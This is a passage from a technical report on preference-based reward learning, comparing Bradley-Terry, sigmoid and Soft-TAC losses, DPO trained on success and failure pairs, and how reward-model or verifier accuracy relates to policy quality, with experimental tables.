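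The theorem requires at least two responses with different true rewards and a reference model that gives every response some probability. For training to produce a rank-preserving reward, more than half of the labelers must also prefer the response with the higher true reward in every pair, and the data must be unlimited and cover every pair of responses. Real datasets often contain two responses per prompt and are far from meeting these data requirements. When all the assumptions hold, many losses recover the right order, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the Bradley-Terry loss.

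The guaranteed improvement can also be tiny. The table shows the average true reward for prompt 1 of the running example, with equal reference probabilities. Every set of scores has the right order.

| Learned scores for a, b, c | β | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 1.33 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 1 | 1.34 |
| 1.1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 1.1, 1, 0 | 0.078 | 2.56 |
| 3, 1, 0 (true rewards) | 1 | 2.65 |

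The best possible policy always gives response a and earns a reward of 3. With β at 0.078, the scores 1.1, 1 and 0 move the policy as far from the reference model, in KL divergence, as the true rewards do at β = 1. The resulting policy earns almost as much as the one from the true rewards. For a single prompt, tuning β can therefore make up for most of the damage from wrong distances between scores, at least in this example.

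Tuning β does not help when improving the policy on one prompt makes it worse on another. Suppose prompt 1 has only responses a and b, and a language model cannot make a more likely than b without making e more likely than d by the same amount on the other prompt. The change is worthwhile because a is 2 points better than b, while e is only 1 point worse than d. But if the learned margins are 0.1 for a over b and 1 for d over e, training shifts the policy toward b and d, even though both pairs are ranked correctly. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the total average reward for the two prompts falls from the reference model's 7.50 to 7.39.

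The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes the policy can set every response's probability freely. Whitfill and Slocum's objection to ordinal labels depends on the same kind of trade-off between prompts.

### Losses that keep only the order

Nishimori and colleagues use their theorem to justify losses that give up the distances in exchange for resistance to labeling mistakes. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) is the same constant K for every margin d. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^d), has this property with K = 1, but the logistic loss does not. If random mistakes reverse a share ε of the labels, the average loss for a margin d becomes

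(1 − ε)ℓ(d) + εℓ(−d) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(d) + εK.

The mistakes shrink the loss and add a constant, so the scores that minimize it stay the same as long as ε is below one half.

The drawback is that the sigmoid loss does not recover the size of the margin. Its average keeps falling as the margin grows, whether 73% or 95% of labelers prefer b to c. The logistic loss recovers the true margin of 1 from the original labels, 73% of which favor b. If 20% of the labels are reversed, however, only 64% favor b, and the margin it recovers falls to 0.57.

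Nishimori and colleagues extend their result to biased mistakes, such as those of an annotator who favors GPT-4's responses regardless of quality. Their proof swaps the positions of the two responses at random. This works for a bias toward whichever response comes first, provided that the presentation order is random, but not for a bias toward GPT-4, because swapping positions does not change which response GPT-4 wrote. Suppose 60% of unbiased labels would favor the better response, which GPT-4 did not write, and the bias reverses 40% of those labels but none of the others. Only 36% of the recorded labels would then favor the better response, so a symmetric loss would learn the wrong order for that pair.

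The experiments support the method when label mistakes are random, which is the easier case. In the first experiment, reward models were trained on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with the digit as the true reward and Bradley-Terry labels. Without added mistakes, models trained with the sigmoid loss ordered 91.2% of test pairs correctly, and those trained with the logistic loss 89.8%. With 40% of the labels reversed, the figures were 68.8% and 58.3%.

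They then used the sigmoid loss in place of DPO's logistic loss to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

| Labels reversed | HH-RLHF, DPO | HH-RLHF, sigmoid | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 85.8% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
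| 20% | 81.8% | 84.4% | 58.3% | 63.5% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 82.1% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

Both losses used the same labels, so the gain comes from the form of the loss. The sigmoid loss did better even without added mistakes, although it cannot recover distances. But all methods used the same β and learning rate, which affect different losses differently. Tuning each method separately would have made the comparison fairer.

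### Training on agreement with a person's preferences

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) derives nearly the same loss from a measure of accuracy, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). TAC compares the preferences implied by a reward function with a person's preferences over pairs of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of behavior. It is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that handles ties.

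Training needs a smooth function, so instead of counting correctly ordered pairs, Muslimani and colleagues use a loss called Soft-TAC, which assigns each pair the value 1 − tanh(αd), where d is the total reward of the preferred trajectory minus that of the rejected one, and α controls how sharply the loss responds to d. This equals 2/(1 + e^(2αd)), so Soft-TAC is the sigmoid loss with a rescaled margin. They prove that when the labels contain no mistakes and α grows without limit, the best rewards are exactly those that agree with every label, regardless of the distances between the trajectories.

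The sigmoid loss gives badly misordered pairs much less weight than the Bradley-Terry loss (also called cross-entropy) does. At a margin of −3, the gradient that raises the margin has magnitude 0.953 under the Bradley-Terry loss and 0.045 under the sigmoid loss. Under the sigmoid loss, a pair that the model cannot fit therefore has little effect on the rest of the training.

This made a large difference in Gran Turismo 7, a racing simulator. The researchers formed 1,429 pairs from 56 recorded laps and labeled the faster lap in each pair as preferred. They used the pairs to learn how heavily the reward should weight progress along the track, keeping all the other weights fixed. They then trained driving policies on the learned rewards and tested the policies with 552 cars.

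| Reward | Weight on progress | Average lap time | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 seconds | 1.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 seconds | 11.0 |
| Simulator's default | 1.0 | 276.0 seconds | 5.0 |

Soft-TAC was significantly better than both alternatives on lap time and incomplete laps. Muslimani and colleagues explain that some pairs remained misordered and that, under cross-entropy, the large gradients from these pairs canceled those from the correctly ordered pairs, so the weight stopped growing.

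The setup probably worsened cross-entropy's results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scale of the rewards also determines how predictable the labels are. Because every other weight was fixed, the one free weight had to reflect both this predictability and the importance of progress. The labels came from lap times rather than human judgment, so the experiment doesn't test resistance to human error either.

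For a task with 19 opponents, the researchers trained aggressive and timid drivers from 118 preferences. The aggressive Soft-TAC drivers left the track significantly more often than the aggressive cross-entropy drivers, but did not finish in a significantly better position. The timid Soft-TAC drivers tended to have fewer collisions and overtaking attempts than the timid cross-entropy drivers, though the differences were just short of significant.

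On three simpler tasks, with human preferences, the two losses were hard to distinguish:

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Environment's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, successful landings | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |

None of the differences between the two losses was statistically significant, although Reacher came close, with a p-value of 0.055. On Reacher and Hopper, the differences were also small compared with the gap between either loss and the environment's own reward. The annotators may have valued behavior that the environment's reward does not measure, in which case even a perfect model of their preferences would not have closed the gap.

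### Learning from successes and failures

A developer can make preference pairs without annotators by sampling responses, checking each one and pairing a success with a failure. Sarangi and Sinha work out what a policy learns from such pairs. Let Q(x, y) be the probability that response y succeeds, π₀ the base policy that generated the responses, and V(x) its overall success rate. Successful and failed responses then have the distributions

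π₊(y|x) = π₀(y|x) Q(x, y)/V(x) and π₋(y|x) = π₀(y|x) (1 − Q(x, y))/(1 − V(x)).

The two responses in a pair are independent, so by Pukdee and colleagues' result the recovered reward is log(π₊/π₋). The base policy's probabilities cancel, which leaves log(Q/(1 − Q)), the log-odds of success, plus an offset that depends only on the prompt. When DPO uses the base policy as its reference model, the resulting policy is proportional to π₀ · (Q/(1 − Q))^(1/β).

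The log-odds rank responses in the same order as the success probabilities but space them differently. Raising a response's success rate from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to its log-odds, and raising it from 90% to 99% adds 2.4, although the first change prevents more than four times as many failures. DPO's policy therefore does not have the highest success rate possible for its distance from the base policy.

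The resulting drop in success rate can be small. For three equally likely responses with success rates of 99%, 90% and 50%, DPO with β = 1 gives a policy that succeeds 97.8% of the time. A policy trained with the success rates themselves as rewards that moves equally far from the base policy succeeds 98.1% of the time.

Sarangi and Sinha give an example in which DPO does worse than simply fine-tuning on the successful responses. Two equally likely responses succeed 80% and 20% of the time. A model fine-tuned on successes chooses the better response 80% of the time and succeeds 68% of the time. DPO matches this when β, the strength of its penalty, is 2. It does worse at higher values and better at lower ones, with a success rate of 58% at β = 5 and 76% at β = 1. The problem here is therefore the choice of β, which a developer can tune.

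They then analyze two losses that require a minimum margin δ:

- **Unweighted:** max(0, δ − [log π(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)])
- **Re-weighted:** the same formula with each probability π divided by the base policy's probability π₀

Here y₊ is the successful response and y₋ the failed one. The weights come from the base policy's probabilities, not from the rewards. Each loss can also include λ times the ordinary fine-tuning loss on successful responses. Both margin terms are within-pair losses, although Sarangi and Sinha call them contrastive.

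Both losses stop widening a pair's margin once it reaches δ, but they measure the margin from different starting points. Suppose the base policy already chooses the better of the same two responses 80% of the time. With unlimited data and λ = 0, the results are:

| Training | Probability of the better response | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 80% | 68% |
| Successes only | 94% | 76% |
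| Unweighted, δ = 0.5 | 62% | 57% |
| Re-weighted, δ = 0.5 | 87% | 72% |
| Unweighted, δ = 2 | 88% | 73% |
| Re-weighted, δ = 2 | 97% | 78% |

Every policy in the table gives the better response a higher probability, yet their success rates range from 57% to 78%. The unweighted loss with δ = 0.5 makes the policy worse because it lowers the log-probability margin from the base policy's 1.39 to 0.5. Success is partly random, so the worse response sometimes wins a pair, and those pairs push the margin down. The re-weighted loss adds δ to the base policy's margin, so it keeps the existing preference.

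Sarangi and Sinha prove that the re-weighted loss never lowers the base policy's success rate, for any δ and λ. It does at least as well as the unweighted loss if the base policy gives better responses higher probability, and at most as well if the base policy ranks the responses in reverse. For single-step problems, both losses match or beat fine-tuning on successes when δ and λ are large enough. Neither loss can beat fine-tuning on successes if every response either always succeeds or always fails, as when a reliable checker grades mathematical answers, because fine-tuning on successes is then already perfect.

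For any λ above zero, the unweighted loss correctly orders every pair that fine-tuning on successes would order correctly. The re-weighted loss is guaranteed to do this only when δ and λ are large, because its final probabilities still include the base policy's preferences.

### Reward and ranking in practice

Sarangi and Sinha tested both losses on a search task in which a language model generates identifiers for 8.8 million passages. They started from three stages of the model's training. An existing reward model supplied the success probabilities. A second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 8,000 UltraFeedback prompts, again with success probabilities from a reward model. The table gives the average success probability for the early and final search models and for the second experiment.

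| Training | Search, early | Search, final | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 0.530 | 0.631 | 0.525 |
| Successes only | 0.647 | 0.695 | 0.547 |
| DPO | 0.490 | 0.651 | 0.588 |
| Unweighted | 0.683 | 0.720 | 0.592 |
| Re-weighted | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.636 |

The pairwise methods learned from the same successes and failures, so the differences between them come from the form of the loss. The re-weighted loss produced the highest reward in every column, but on the search task it exceeded the unweighted loss by only 0.001 to 0.004.

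The unweighted loss nevertheless did slightly better on several ranking measures, which test whether relevant passages appear near the top of the results. This fits the theory, but the ranking measures also use a different standard from the reward. They rely on existing relevance labels for the passages, while the reward comes from a model's judgment.

Sarangi and Sinha separated the choice of passages from their order by keeping each model's top 100 passages and letting the reward model reorder them. Settings with a large δ and some weight on fine-tuning produced the best sets of passages and also earned the highest reward. The models' original order was best in settings with no fine-tuning term. A developer who only needs a ranked list may therefore prefer a different loss than a developer who samples responses from the policy.

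Fine-tuning on successes shows the same split. It raised the average reward of the early search model's sampled outputs from 0.530 to 0.647, but the average reward of the 100 outputs found by searching for the most probable ones fell from 0.394 to 0.386.

In the instruction-following experiments with λ = 0, raising δ from 27.8 to 278.1 lowered the reward of the policy trained with the re-weighted loss from 0.636 to 0.509, below the base policy's 0.525. In theory, the re-weighted loss can never make the policy worse, but the theorem assumes unlimited data, perfect optimization and a policy that can represent any set of probabilities.

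### Accuracy as a predictor of policy quality

Pair accuracy ignores how strongly the scores distinguish between the responses that a policy actually generates. Suppose a policy has an adjustable number for each response, and its probabilities are a softmax of these numbers. Reinforcement learning then changes the number for response y in proportion to

π(y|x) · (r̂(x, y) − average r̂ under π).

If the generated responses all have nearly the same score, every change to the policy is small, even if the scores rank the responses perfectly. The spread of these scores is called reward variance. Another 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argues that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if this variance is low.

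The two invented models from the start of the report illustrate this. The first scores a, b and c at 3, 0.9 and 1, so it ranks b and c in the wrong order. The second scores them at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which is the correct order. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy for the first model has an average true reward of 2.48, compared with 1.43 for the second. Lowering β would correct the second model's small scale if that scale were the same for every prompt, but not if it varied.

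Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate good responses from terrible ones by a wide margin but hardly distinguish among good ones. Such a model would be useful for training a weak policy but nearly useless for training a strong one, even though its accuracy on a fixed test set is the same in both cases.

Experiments that measured both accuracy and policy quality had mixed results. On ResponseRank's control tasks, more accurate reward models usually led to better policies, but not always. With Poolwise, better selection of training responses did not lead to a detectably better policy.

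Muslimani and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in a small user study. Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, where a vehicle has to land between two flags. All saw the total reward their weights gave each trajectory in 15 pairs, along with an expert's preferences. Six also saw the TAC. Policies trained on those six participants' final weights landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five, a statistically significant difference. The TAC was therefore a useful guide, even though it measures only how well the reward's ordering of trajectories agrees with the expert's.

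A measure of accuracy can also fall because the policy has improved. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) study verifiers that check only one of two requirements for success, such as whether a mathematical answer has the right format. They measure how often such a verifier scores a successful response above a failed one, counting ties as half. For a perfect format checker, this equals 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failed responses that have the right format. As the policy learns the format, q approaches 1 and the measure approaches 0.5, the same as random guessing.

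This happened on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. DPO training raised the policy's success rate from 30% to 65%, while the format verifier's measured accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The verifier still recognized badly formatted answers 99.5% of the time. An exact format checker's accuracy fell almost as much, from 0.92 to 0.52.

The low figure still correctly indicated that selection would be poor. After training, the system's own selector picked a successful response from 16 candidates on 67% of problems, barely better than picking at random. Cieślak and Łubiński warn against responding to such a fall by retraining the verifier only on the new policy's responses. In a separate experiment, the verifier checked whether a pipeline for processing heart signals stayed within time and memory limits. Retraining it this way made it worse at that task when the labels recorded only overall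 success. Labels that recorded whether the pipeline met the limits prevented most of the decline. Adding responses from the earlier policy, which still failed to meet the limits, to the data with those labels restored the verifier's performance.
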